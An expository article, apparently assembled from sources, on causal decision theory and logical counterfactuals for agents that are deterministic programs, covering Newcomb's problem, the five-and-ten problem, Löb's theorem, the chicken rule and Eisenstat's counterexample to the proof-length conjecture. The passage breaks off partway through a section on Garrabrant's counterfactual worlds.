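# Causal decision theory and logical counterfactuals: the problem of direction and the role of logical induction

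## What does causal decision theory ask, and why apply it to logical facts?

According to causal decision theory (CDT), a rational agent chooses the action whose effects have the highest expected utility, where an action's effects are whatever would happen if the agent took it. Philosophers developed CDT in the 1970s and early 1980s, largely in response to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a choice that someone else has already predicted. According to its main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), a rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility conditional on taking it.

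More recent work, much of it from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the forum LessWrong, applies the causal question to agents that are deterministic computer programs. The code of such a program fixes its output, so asking what would happen if it returned something else means supposing a mathematical falsehood. Researchers still disagree about how to reason from that falsehood, including which other facts should change along with it.

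### Two readings of "if"

An action's expected utility is the average of its possible outcomes' utilities, each weighted by the probability of that outcome if the agent takes the action. An outcome's utility is a number for how much the agent values it. The probabilities can depend on which action the agent takes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* (Paul Weirich, revised 2024) gives the example of a student who does not study because he reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. He ignores that studying raises the probability of passing.

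EDT takes the "if" as ordinary conditional probability. Writing a for an action, o for an outcome and u for utility, with the sum running over all outcomes:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · u(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability of o and a together, divided by the probability of a. CDT puts the probability of a counterfactual in its place:

EU(a) = Σ P(a □→ o) · u(o)

The expression a □→ o means "if the agent were to do a, o would result". Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* uses a standard example, the Kennedy assassination, to distinguish this kind of conditional, a counterfactual, from an indicative one. We accept that if Oswald did not shoot Kennedy, somebody else did, because we know that Kennedy was shot. It is a much stronger claim that if Oswald had not shot Kennedy, somebody else would have, and few people would accept it without evidence of a second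 gunman.

Robert Stalnaker proposed the counterfactual formula in a letter to David Lewis in 1972, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper elaborated it in 1978. Lewis's 1981 formula does not use counterfactuals. It averages over "dependency hypotheses", each of which fully specifies how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what it does now. The versions agree in ordinary cases. They all require the agent to have some view of what depends on what before it decides, and the formulas do not supply that view.

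### Surgery on a causal graph

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a way to write down such a view. In a causal graph, each variable is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first helps determine the second. To evaluate an action, the agent performs surgery on the graph. It sets the action node to a chosen value a, cuts the arrows into that node, and recomputes only what is downstream, meaning whatever depends on the action. Upstream facts, which help determine the action, keep their probabilities. (Upstream and downstream describe dependence, not time.) Pearl writes the operation as do(Act = a).

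A graph with three nodes shows why many philosophers find causal decision theory (CDT) attractive. Suppose that a lesion in the arteries makes people love smoking and also gives them a fatal cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. The graph has one arrow from Lesion to Smoking and another from Lesion to Cancer. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), 99% of people with the lesion develop the cancer and 1% of people without it do. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000. An agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) who treats smoking as strong evidence of the lesion will refrain, although refraining does not prevent cancer. Lewis called this "managing the news". A CDT agent sets the Smoking node directly, which cuts the arrow from Lesion. The probability of cancer is then the same whether or not the agent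 smokes, so smoking is worth $1,000 more.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the example is contrived, partly because the correlation would disappear in a population of EDT agents, none of whom would smoke. It still isolates the purpose of surgery, which is to stop an agent from treating an outcome that is merely correlated with its action as an effect of that action.

### Newcomb's problem with numbers

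Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box A holds $1,000, and an opaque box B holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only box B ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Before the agent chooses, a predictor who is right 99% of the time puts $1,000,000 in box B if she predicts one-boxing or leaves it empty if she predicts two-boxing, and then goes away.

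| | She predicted one-boxing | She predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let a dollar count as one unit of utility. Under EDT the agent's action is evidence about the prediction, so the 99% enters both calculations:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

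The EDT agent takes one box. With these payoffs, one-boxing has the higher conditional expected payoff whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

Under CDT the agent consults a graph. Its predisposition has an arrow to its act and another to the prediction, the prediction determines what is in box B, and the act and box B together determine the payoff. Surgery on the act cuts the link to the predisposition. Box B lies off to the side, not downstream, so the probability that it is full is some number p whichever act the agent considers:

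- One-boxing: p × $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is better by exactly $1,000 for every value of p, so the CDT agent takes both boxes. The predictor can follow the same argument and predict this choice, so the agent will usually find box B empty.

Defenders of one-boxing point to that last fact. Causal theorists reply that the problem rewards irrational people, and that taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whether the opaque box is full or empty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a causal theorist can agree that it would be rational to become disposed to one-box before the prediction, while holding that one-boxing itself is irrational. A perfect predictor does not change the argument, since the agent's act still does not cause the prediction. The two sides therefore disagree about which facts an agent should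 hold fixed when it imagines acting differently, not about how often predictors are right.

### The agent as a program

So far the predisposition in the graph has been a black box. Suppose instead that the agent is a deterministic program A() and that its whole environment is a larger program U(), which runs A() somewhere inside itself and returns the utility the agent ends up with. *From halting oracles to modal logic* uses a very small universe of this sort, in which U() returns 10 if A() takes one particular action and 5 otherwise. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, writes Newcomb's problem in the same way. With 1 for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing, it comes to this:

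```
def U():
    box_b = 1000000 if A() == 1 else 0   # the prediction
    if A() == 1:                         # the act
        return box_b
    return box_b + 1000
```

The predictor is perfect because she runs the agent's own code. A() can read the source code of both programs, though its copies in U() are not labeled. It can still work out from the text of U() that an output of 1 goes with $1,000,000 and an output of 2 with $1,000.

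Suppose that A() in fact returns 1. The sentence "A() returns 2" is then false in the same way as "6288 + 1048 = 3159". No change in the agent's surroundings or history would make it true, because it is about what a fixed piece of code computes. Yet to choose 1 because it is better, A() has to evaluate what would happen if it returned 2. A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would hold if a mathematical statement, such as one about a program's output, had a different truth value. Philosophers also use the word "counterpossible" for conditionals that start from an impossibility.

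Both standard formulas have problems here. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) observe in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that an accurate enough description of a deterministic agent gives probability zero to every action but one. EDT would then have the agent divide by zero when evaluating the other actions. Leaving the agent slightly uncertain about its own action avoids this, but may only replace an undefined answer with a bad one. In their example, an agent will almost certainly take a poor action and would take the best one only if a cosmic ray struck its circuits. Taking the best action is therefore evidence of damage, and EDT may rank it lower for that reason.

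CDT avoids the division because surgery does not require the action to have positive probability beforehand. But the agent must first choose which node to intervene on. In the program above, the natural node for the bodily act is the second call to A(). If A() returns 1 and we set the second call to 2 while leaving the first alone, the calculation gives $1,001,000. This is the causal theorist's answer, but U() cannot return it whatever A() computes, since both calls run the same code on the same (empty) input. To get $1,000, we have to change the output of A() everywhere it runs.

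### Why some authors change the output

The case for applying causal decision theory (CDT) to logical facts is easiest to see without a predictor. Soares and Fallenstein describe two identical deterministic agents who play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma and know that they are identical. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The agents cannot communicate, so neither act causes the other. Under CDT, each agent assigns a fixed probability p to the other's cooperating, so it expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting. Both agents therefore defect, and each gets 1.

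The calculation gives weight to cases in which one agent cooperates and the other defects, which are impossible because the same computation produces both acts. If an agent instead supposes that the computation has a different output, both acts change together, without any signal having to pass between the players, and the agent compares payoffs of 2 and 1.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the situation to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither influences the other, but anyone who sees one add 6288 and 1048 and display 7336 can be fairly sure what the other will display for the same input. In their view, a predictor with a good model of the agent is like the second calculator, and imagining the agent acting differently while the prediction stays the same is like imagining the first calculator displaying 3159 while the sum remains 7336.

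A causal theorist could accept the comparison and reject the conclusion. Calculators do malfunction, and surgery on the bodily act describes something very like a malfunction, in which the program computes one thing and the hand does another. The two sides dispute whether a deliberating agent should treat its alternatives as departures from its own program or as different results of it. Treating them as different results seems clearly more useful for a designer who must choose the code that both twins will run, but the arithmetic alone does not determine which view an agent already facing the boxes should take.

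Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory takes the second option. An agent following it asks which output of its decision function would lead to the best outcome. To evaluate an output, the agent performs surgery on a node that represents the function's output rather than on a node for the physical act. Whatever depends on the function changes too, including other agents' accurate predictions of it, and everything else stays fixed.

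In Newcomb's problem with a 99% predictor, this gives $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, the same figures as EDT. The two theories differ on the lesion problem. A lesion does not compute or model the agent's decision function, so Cancer is not downstream of the function's output, and the agent smokes. The two problems get different verdicts solely because the graph for Newcomb's problem has an arrow from the function to the prediction, while the graph for the lesion problem has no arrow from the function to the cancer.

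The paper acknowledges that its theory does not yet include a method for drawing such graphs. It assumes that the agent is given the structure of logical dependence, just as a CDT agent is given its causal graph, and describes inferring that structure from observation and experiment as perhaps the theory's largest open problem. It also considers avoiding the problem by asking "what if I used a different decision function?" instead of "what if my function had a different output?". This does not help, because the predictor has modelled the function that the agent really uses, so the agent would still have to imagine her predicting as though that function had behaved like a different one.

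Yudkowsky and Soares regard the gap as technical rather than philosophical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory. The comparison only partly supports them, because a mathematician exploring a conjecture does not know that it is false and stops once somebody refutes it. An agent that can work out its own output may have to keep assessing a supposition that it can refute. Arbital's more modest defence is that, although the operator for logical counterfactuals lacks a full formal definition, many discussions of CDT have taken causal counterfactuals for granted in much the same way.

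### Proof and consistency

Much of the work on these questions gives the agent a precise way to draw conclusions about A() and U(), usually by searching for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the whole numbers. The axioms of PA describe zero, the step from each number to the next, addition and multiplication. They also include induction, the principle that if a property holds of zero, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then it holds of every number. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a fixed rule of logic, so a machine can check it.

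Arithmetic can describe programs because numbers can encode text, including source code and the complete record of a run. "A() returns 1" can therefore be written as a sentence of arithmetic. If A() is an ordinary program that halts with output 1, PA has a proof of this sentence, which in effect retraces the run, and a proof that A() does not return 2.

A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. In ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent theory proves every sentence and is useless as a guide. Soundness is a stronger property. A sound theory of the whole numbers proves only what is true of them. Slepnev at first confused the two properties, and a reader corrected him. His agent can consult a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any given program ever stops, so PA may be unable to prove what the agent actually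 does. If PA wrongly proved that such an agent would not take some action, it would be unsound, but it might still be consistent.

An agent also cannot take logical counterfactuals directly from the theorems of PA, because everything follows from a contradiction. Once PA proves that A() does not return 2, it also proves "if A() returns 2, then U() returns 1,000", and the same sentence with zero or ten million in place of 1,000. Only the first is useful to someone choosing between boxes, but all of them are theorems, and their proofs do not show which facts depend on the agent's output.

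## Why does logic not say which facts depend on which?

### Ordinary counterfactuals under determinism

Counterfactuals about physical events raise a milder version of this problem. Suppose the laws of nature are deterministic, so that the laws and the state of the world at any time together fix everything that happens afterwards. A moment ago you did not blink. If you had blinked, the distant past would presumably have been the same, and the laws of nature would still have held. But the actual past and laws together entail that you did not blink, so they cannot both hold in a situation where you did.

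Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, turns the puzzle into a valid argument with three plausible premises:

- Past: if you had blinked, some early stretch of history would still have gone exactly as it did.
- Laws: if you had blinked, every true law of nature would still have been true.
- Closure: if you had blinked, anything that follows necessarily from things that would have been true would also have been true.

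Given determinism, these imply that every actual truth would still have been true if you had blinked, including that you did not blink. Anyone who finds that absurd has to reject a premise.

People hold different things fixed in different conversations, which makes the choice harder. Dorr borrows an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson about someone standing at a tenth-floor window above a concrete pavement. It is reasonable for this person to think "if I had jumped, I would have been killed", but it can also be reasonable to think "if I had jumped, it would only have been because someone had put a safety net in place". The second thought backtracks, meaning it traces a difference at one time to a difference at an earlier time. Causal decision theory (CDT) needs counterfactuals like the first, which leave the pavement as it was and follow the jump forward to its consequences.

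David Lewis's 1979 account of these forward-looking counterfactuals gives up Laws. He imagines a world that matches ours until shortly before the choice, when a small "miracle", an event that breaks our laws, leads to a different choice. The past differs only in this short run-up to the choice. An example from Jonathan Bennett, repeated in the blog post *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, shows why a run-up is hard to avoid altogether. A dam bursts and sweeps away the cars on a valley road. If there had been no cars on the road at that moment, nobody would have died. Nobody would have investigated how the cars vanished either, because we imagine that they never drove onto the road, not that they disappeared from it. Dorr gives up Past instead. On his view, the laws hold and a different choice would have required different conditions all the way back.

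Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, argues that both answers cause trouble for CDT, using bets adapted from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Suppose you are certain that the laws are deterministic and that the initial conditions of the universe were c. You may take one of two bets:

| | Initial conditions were c | Initial conditions were not c |
|---|---|---|
| Bet a | $10 | $0 |
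| Bet b | $1 | $11 |

Bet a looks obviously right. But suppose that counterfactuals backtrack, so that if you had bet differently, the initial conditions would have been different. If you are going to take a, you will win $10, but you would have won $11 if you had taken b. If you are going to take b, you will win $1, but you would have won nothing if you had taken a. Bet b pays more in both cases, so CDT recommends it. Lewis's account has the same problem when the bets are about whether anything ever breaks a law of nature. Some philosophers reply that these are not genuine decisions, or that they are too outlandish for our judgments about them to carry much weight.

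Gallow keeps Past and Laws and gives up Closure. On his theory, a counterfactual is true if surgery on some correct causal model yields it, and the variables in a correct model must be able to take any combination of values. One correct model contains your choice and the initial conditions, with no arrow between them, so surgery on the choice does not change the initial conditions. Another contains your choice and whether the laws hold, and surgery on the choice does not affect whether they hold. No correct model contains all three variables, because the actual laws and initial conditions together rule out a different choice. So if you had chosen differently, the past would have been the same, and the laws would have held, but it does not follow that both would have been true together. On this theory, CDT recommends bet a in each problem.

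One objection to Gallow's theory, raised in the blog post about it, is that an agent must accept a bet on the laws and a bet on the past, yet the theory gives no verdict on a single bet that combines them. An agent also needs causal knowledge to use the theory, because Gallow holds that we must know what influences an event, and what it influences, before we can evaluate a causal counterfactual about it. For physical events, we get much of this knowledge from the order of time and our experience of causes.

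### Implication without direction

The source code and the rules of arithmetic together fix a deterministic program's output, playing the part that the past and the laws of nature play for a person. A universe with different initial conditions is possible, but no possible world contains the same code, correctly run on the same input, with a different output.

The accounts above mostly set such suppositions aside. Dorr restricts the general form of Closure to possible suppositions, partly because of sentences such as "if I were a poached egg". If it is impossible for a person to be a poached egg, then everything follows from the supposition, and the unrestricted principle implies that if I were a poached egg, I would be a normal human being. If a program does not return 2, the restricted principle never applies to the supposition that it does. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of problems for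 agents that are part of the world they reason about, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call conditionals with such suppositions "counterlogicals" and observe that most existing accounts of counterfactuals do not cover them.

Peano arithmetic (PA), the formal theory in which these agents look for proofs, has only a much weaker kind of "if". The sentence φ → ψ means just that either φ is false or ψ is true, so a false antecedent implies everything. It is also equivalent to its contrapositive, "if ψ is false, then φ is false". For the program that represents Newcomb's problem, PA proves "if A() returns 2, box B is empty", which is equivalent to "if box B is not empty, A() does not return 2". PA also proves the converse, so the two facts imply each other. A programmer who reads the code can see that the contents of the box are computed from the output. This direction is not part of the theorems,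 so an agent that has only the theorems could equally conclude that its output depends on the box.

We cannot use physical time to decide which logical facts depend on which, because a sentence such as "PA is consistent" has no date, and neither does "A() returns 2" if we read it as a claim about what some code computes.

### The five-and-ten problem

It might seem that an agent could ignore all this in an easy case. Suppose it may take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant write the situation as two programs, which can refer to each other's source code:

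```
def U():
    if A() == 10: return 10
    if A() == 5:  return 5

def A():
    spend a long time looking for proofs of sentences of the form
        "(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)"
        with x and y taken from 0, 5 and 10
    if there is a proof with x > y: return 5
    otherwise: return 10
```

The agent takes the five only if it finds a proof that the five is worth more, and otherwise takes the ten. If it searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the five, even though the universe returns whatever the agent takes.

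The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "PA proves P". Löb's theorem then reads:

If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

According to the theorem, PA can prove the assumption □P → P only when it can also prove P. An essay in the review *Inference* rightly calls this result surprising. The assumption looks almost empty, since it is true for every sentence P if PA is sound.

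For the agent, let P be the sentence "if A() returns 5 then U() returns 5, and if A() returns 10 then U() returns 0". The argument, which PA can carry out, goes as follows:

1. Suppose that PA proves P.
2. The agent will then find a proof with x = 5 and y = 0. Since 5 is greater than 0, it returns 5.
3. U() therefore returns 5, which makes the first half of P true.
4. A() does not return 10, so the second half of P has a false antecedent and is true as well.
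5. So if PA proves P, then P is true. PA has now proved □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.

The agent finds the proof and takes the five. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent rejects the ten because it has proved that taking the ten would bring nothing, and it can prove this only because it rejects the ten. This reasoning contains no logical error. P is true, PA is consistent, and the agent has done exactly what its code requires. The mistake was to use "A() = 10 → U() = 0" to judge what taking the ten would bring.

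Löb's theorem places no limit on the length of proofs, but a real agent has to stop searching at some point. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version for reasoners with limited resources, so a finite search does not by itself protect an agent from Löbian arguments.

The example depends partly on how the agent treats its two options. The agent returns 5 when it finds a proof and 10 when it does not, and if these were reversed, the same reasoning would lead it to return 10. Demski and Garrabrant admit that this is a slight cheat. They then consider an agent that searches for any proof about what both actions bring, shortest proofs first, and takes the better action. In the simple universe this agent takes the 10, because the genuine proof is very short. But we can replace U() with a program that provably does the same thing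 and is much harder to analyse. The genuine proof then has to deal with the added complexity, while the spurious proof can bypass it and does not get much longer, so the agent may find the spurious proof first.

More thinking does not correct the error, since a longer search makes the spurious proof easier to find. Uncertainty often does not help either, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces this problem can apply the same argument to the case where it does. Checking proofs more carefully also fails to protect the agent. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, an early forum post that credits the researcher Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, describes an agent that verifies a proof supplied from outside and acts on it if it shows some action to be best. A malicious proof searcher can give this agent a valid proof that still leads it to a bad choice. Agents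 that rely on market prices instead of proofs have a version of the problem too.

People seldom have this difficulty, though their counterfactuals can be just as odd. Someone who knows she will take the ten might think she would take the five only if she had gone blind. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this belief does no harm, because she still sees that the five is worse and takes the ten. The formal agent's absurd belief does harm because it is about the better option and stops the agent from choosing it.

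### Playing chicken with the universe

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen 2014) identifies the self-knowledge that makes spurious proofs possible. The paper studies updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent compares policies by supposing that its own algorithm follows each of them. The paper's agent has a halting oracle, so it can find out whether PA proves any given sentence. For each action, it goes through the possible utilities in a fixed order and stores the first one for which PA proves "if I take this action, I get this utility". It then takes the action with the highest stored utility.

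Suppose that the agent tests a payoff of 5 first for the five-dollar bill and a payoff of 0 first for the ten. If PA proves that the agent does not take the ten, it also proves "if the agent takes the ten, it gets 0", since the antecedent is false. The agent tests that sentence first, so it stores 0 for the ten. It stores 5 for the five and takes the five. Therefore, if PA proves that the agent does not take the ten, the agent does not take the ten. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it also proves that the agent does not take the ten, and the agent takes the five. If the agent had tested 10 first for both bills, it would have taken the ten, so its choice depends on the order in which it tests the payoffs.

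The usual fix, due to Vladimir Nesov, is for the agent to check whether PA proves that it does not take an action a before looking for the consequences of a. If it finds such a proof, it takes a at once. This is called the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe", after the game in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If PA proved that the agent would not take a, the agent would take a, and PA would have proved a falsehood. So if PA is sound, no such proof exists. The rule never forces an action, and no theorem of the form "if I take a, I get u" can follow merely from a proof that the agent does not take a.

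Benson-Tilsen shows that, for this class of agents, something like the chicken rule is unavoidable. The agent's choice depends only on the true utility of each action and on the first utility it tests for each. The only search order that guarantees the best choice, whatever the payoffs, starts every search at the highest possible utility (or at a formal infinity above all utilities). This has the same effect as Nesov's rule. If PA proved that the agent would not take some action, the agent would store the top value for that action and choose an action that PA had proved it would not take. The theorem covers agents with an oracle in a known universe whose payoffs depend only on what the agent does, so it does not rule out better repairs for other designs.

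The rule also has drawbacks, which Benson-Tilsen acknowledges. The agent sabotages its knowledge of itself, and it is unclear whether it would keep the clause if it could rewrite its own code. The rule is also hard to extend to probabilities. An agent could take any action it assigned probability zero, but in at least one formal framework this may only raise the action's probability to an infinitesimal.

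The chicken rule removes only conditionals that hold because PA has refuted their antecedents. It guarantees that the supposition "I take a" is compatible with what PA can prove, but what follows from that supposition may not be an effect of a.

### Proof length and its counterexample

Scott Garrabrant suggested a different way to separate good conditionals from bad ones, by the length of their proofs. Consider an agent that one-boxes in Newcomb's problem. PA proves "if A() returns 2, box B is empty" in a few steps, by reading the relevant lines of U(). It also proves "if A() returns 2, box B is full", but the obvious proof first has to establish that A() returns 1, which may take a long time if A() is complicated. The good conditional has the short proof. Garrabrant's conjecture generalises this:

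If the shortest proof of φ → ψ is much shorter than the shortest proof of φ → ¬ψ, then ψ is a legitimate counterfactual consequence of φ.

He deliberately kept the conjecture informal. "Legitimate counterfactual consequence" stands for an intuition that nobody has defined, and he did not specify a proof system or a threshold for "much shorter". The conjecture also gives only a sufficient condition, so it does not cover cases where the two proofs are of similar length. Researchers expected to refute it quickly, and when they failed, they came to call it the "trolljecture".

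Sam Eisenstat then refuted it in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. The example uses this universe and this agent:

```
def U():
    if A() == 2: return 5
    return 10 if PA is consistent, otherwise 0

def A():
    look for a PA proof of "A() = 1 → U() = 10"
    return 1 if there is one, otherwise 2
```

(These are not ordinary programs, since no ordinary program can settle in general what PA proves.) Action 2 pays 5. Action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent, and practically every mathematician believes that it is. Intuitively, then, the agent would get 10 if it took action 1. But PA proves that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0. The proof begins by assuming the opposite, inside PA, and goes through these steps:

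1. Assume that A() = 1 and U() is not 0.
2. PA is consistent, because otherwise U() would have returned 0.
3. The agent took action 1, and by its code it does this only if its proof search succeeds. So PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10".
4. PA can verify that the search succeeds, since it can check the proof that the agent found. So PA also proves "A() = 1".
5. From steps 3 and 4, PA proves that U() = 10. Being consistent, it cannot also prove "A() = 1 → U() = 0", which would give U() the value 0 as well.
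6. If PA does not prove "A() = 1 → U() = 0", then adding the negation of that sentence to PA produces no contradiction. The negation is exactly the assumption in step 1.

So the theory consisting of PA and the assumption in step 1 proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, such a theory can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. The assumption therefore contradicts PA, and PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 0".

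PA cannot prove "A() = 1 → U() is not 0" because, by Gödel's theorem, it cannot rule out its own inconsistency. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so the agent's search would succeed and the agent would take action 1 and get 0. Since PA does prove "A() = 1 → U() = 0", the difference in proof length between the two conditionals is as large as it could be. The conjecture then implies that if the agent took action 1, it would get 0. By the same reasoning, it implies that if the agent took action 1, arithmetic would be inconsistent.

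The conjecture still fails if it is restricted to cases where both conditionals have proofs. Eisenstat's post shows this by limiting the agent's search to proofs of length at most n. The argument for "A() = 1 → U() = 0" still works, and its length grows only in proportion to the logarithm of n. PA can now also prove "A() = 1 → U() = 10", by running the agent to the end and showing that it takes action 2. But this proof must be longer than n, since otherwise the agent would have found it and taken action 1, so the bad conditional still has by far the shorter proof.

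The chicken rule does not help either. This agent could first search for a PA proof that it avoids action 1, but it would find none. If PA proved this, it would also prove "A() = 1 → U() = 10", since the antecedent would be false, and the agent would take action 1. So something other than the vacuous conditionals of the five-and-ten problem must cause the trouble.

### Backward enforcement

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* traces the problem to step 3. The proof search helps determine the action, but in step 3 we suppose the action and infer that the search succeeded, which Eisenstat calls "causally backwards". This inference from effect to cause is logically valid, just as it is valid to infer from wet streets that it has rained, but it is the wrong kind of inference for working out what would happen if the agent took action 1. Surgery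 on a causal graph would prevent it by cutting the link from the proof search to the action. Eisenstat concludes that researchers do not yet have a good equivalent for logical facts.

We can call this pattern backward enforcement, which means supposing an action and thereby forcing a change in the upstream facts that produced it. The term is not standard in the literature. In the counterexample, supposing action 1 forces the proof search to succeed, and then forces PA to be inconsistent. In the bet on the initial conditions of the universe, supposing bet b forces the remote past to change, and b looks attractive only because of that. In both cases the agent credits an action with a change in something that the action does not affect. A later problem, Troll Bridge, shows the same pattern more vividly.

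The conditional seems mistaken even for a reasoner that knows only what PA proves. Perhaps such a reasoner should regard PA's consistency as open, but then it could reasonably be unsure whether action 1 brings 10 or 0. PA's theorem leaves no room for that doubt, and it gives the answer we have less reason to believe. Being unsure whether PA is consistent also doesn't give the reasoner control over whether it is, so the uncertainty wouldn't justify treating action 1 as a way of making PA inconsistent.

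Another response is to tell the reasoner that PA is consistent. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* builds a repaired conjecture on this idea. Let S be a set of axioms that includes the supposed action, and let d(φ) be the length of the shortest proof of φ from S. The post assigns φ the value

ν(φ) = d(¬φ) / (d(¬φ) + d(φ))

and treats it as the probability of φ in the counterfactual. If φ has a proof of length 10 and its negation needs one of length 990, the value is 0.99. This can give sensible answers even when S is inconsistent, as long as any contradiction is far away. A mathematician can reason quite well about what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, because its proof is very long, but can do little with the supposition that 1 + 1 = 3.

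For Eisenstat's example, let S contain PA, the statement that PA is consistent, and A() = 1. A short proof that inspects U() now shows that U() = 10, while proving that U() = 0 requires Gödel's theorem. The value of U() = 10 is therefore close to 1, which is the intuitive answer. But this works because someone noticed which upstream fact was changing and held it fixed by hand. The method would be more convincing if it protected upstream facts that nobody had thought to list.

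Eisenstat produced a further counterexample, to a stronger version that adds the soundness of PA to the axioms, and the post now carries a note that its own version fails too. The counterexample uses any arithmetical statement X that has no short proof and no short refutation, and an agent that chooses between two actions, a and b. Action b pays 5. Action a pays 10 if X is true and 0 if X is false. The agent takes a if it finds a short proof in PA that a pays 10, and otherwise takes b. It finds no such proof, so it takes b. If it had taken a, then by its code it would have found a short proof that a pays 10. Since PA is sound, a would pay 10, and X would be true. This argument is very short and works for every such X, whether X is true, false or undecidable, so supposing that the agent takes a implies X even though X has nothing to do with the agent.

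Some commenters on the post considered this inference harmless, since the agent would have needed such a proof to take a. Others recognised the same backward step that broke the original conjecture. Commenters also gave a reason to allow some inferences from actions to mathematics. Suppose that two programs are written differently but base their decisions on the same mathematical fact. To get from "this program takes a" to "that program takes b", one apparently has to reason back from the first action to the shared fact and then forward to the second action. A complete ban on inferences from actions to mathematics would make it impossible to treat related programs as related.

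### What an account has to do

The order of events in time settles only some questions about which facts depend on an action. A rule that an action cannot change anything that happened before it handles the bet on the initial conditions and holds the result of a past proof search fixed. But the rule gives the wrong answer about predictions, at least for anyone who accepts the case for changing a program's output wherever it occurs. A predictor who runs the agent's code does so before the agent acts, yet her prediction has to change with the code's output. The rule also does not cover facts that have no date.

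| Fact | Earlier than the act? | Should it vary with the program's output? |
|---|---|---|
| The smoker's lesion | Yes | No |
| The result of the agent's own proof search | Yes | No |
| A prediction made by running the agent's code | Yes | Yes |
| The consistency of PA | It has no date | No |
| The payoff | No | Yes |

The last column does not follow the order of time. Everything the output is derived from must stay fixed, such as the agent's code, the theorems it consulted and the laws of arithmetic, while anything derived from the output may change. This states the goal but does not yet give a method, because PA's implications do not show which facts are derived from which.

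One simple way to get a direction is to imagine a different program in the agent's place. Benson-Tilsen notes that an agent could look for proofs about what U() returns when other simple programs replace it. This gives the right values in the five-and-ten problem, where only the chosen action matters, and it requires no impossible supposition. However, supposing a different output was meant to let the agent recognise copies of itself, and replacing the program at one location leaves the copies unchanged. Soares and Fallenstein describe a case where the copies should stay unchanged. If someone can alter one of two twins after the copying and before the game, CDT correctly recommends making that twin defect, since the other twin will not change. An account of logical counterfactuals has to distinguish changing one copy's code in this way from supposing that the shared code has a different output.

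An account of logical counterfactuals also has to give the same answer about an action whether or not the agent will take it. "If the agent took the ten, it would get $10" should be true even of an agent that takes the five. An account that makes it true only of agents that choose well doesn't help agents that choose badly. The chicken rule removes one source of error by excluding proofs of what the agent will do, but it doesn't meet this requirement in Eisenstat's example.

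The hardest cases are those in which a prediction and an output share a source. A predictor might, instead of running the agent's code, check whether PA proves the theorem that the agent's decision depends on. She would be just as accurate as a predictor who runs the code. If we hold the theorem fixed and change only the agent's output, her prediction doesn't change, and the agent reasons like a two-boxer. If we let the theorem change so that her prediction changes too, we have allowed backward enforcement. An account that handles both predictors needs further information about which facts the output represents and which it only depends on.

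## Can logical facts be arranged in a causal graph?

A causal graph could record which logical facts depend on which. If every mathematical fact had a node, and arrows ran from each fact to the facts derived from it, an agent could suppose a different output for its algorithm by removing the arrows into that output's node and changing the node's value. Functional decision theory assumes such a graph, but nobody has constructed one for arithmetic, and correct logical counterfactuals might not fit any graph of this kind.

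### A condition for fitting some graph

Scott Garrabrant gave an exact condition in *Optimal and Causal Counterfactual Worlds*, a forum post from May 2015 or earlier. In his framework, a world is any set of sentences in the language of Peano arithmetic (PA). Worlds may be inconsistent, because supposing a mathematical falsehood can lead to contradictions. The actual world contains exactly the sentences that are true of the whole numbers.

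A function C maps each sentence φ to C(φ), the world we reach by correctly supposing φ. Garrabrant does not define C, because no satisfactory theory of logical counterfactuals exists. He assumes only that φ belongs to C(φ), and that C(φ) is the actual world if φ is true.

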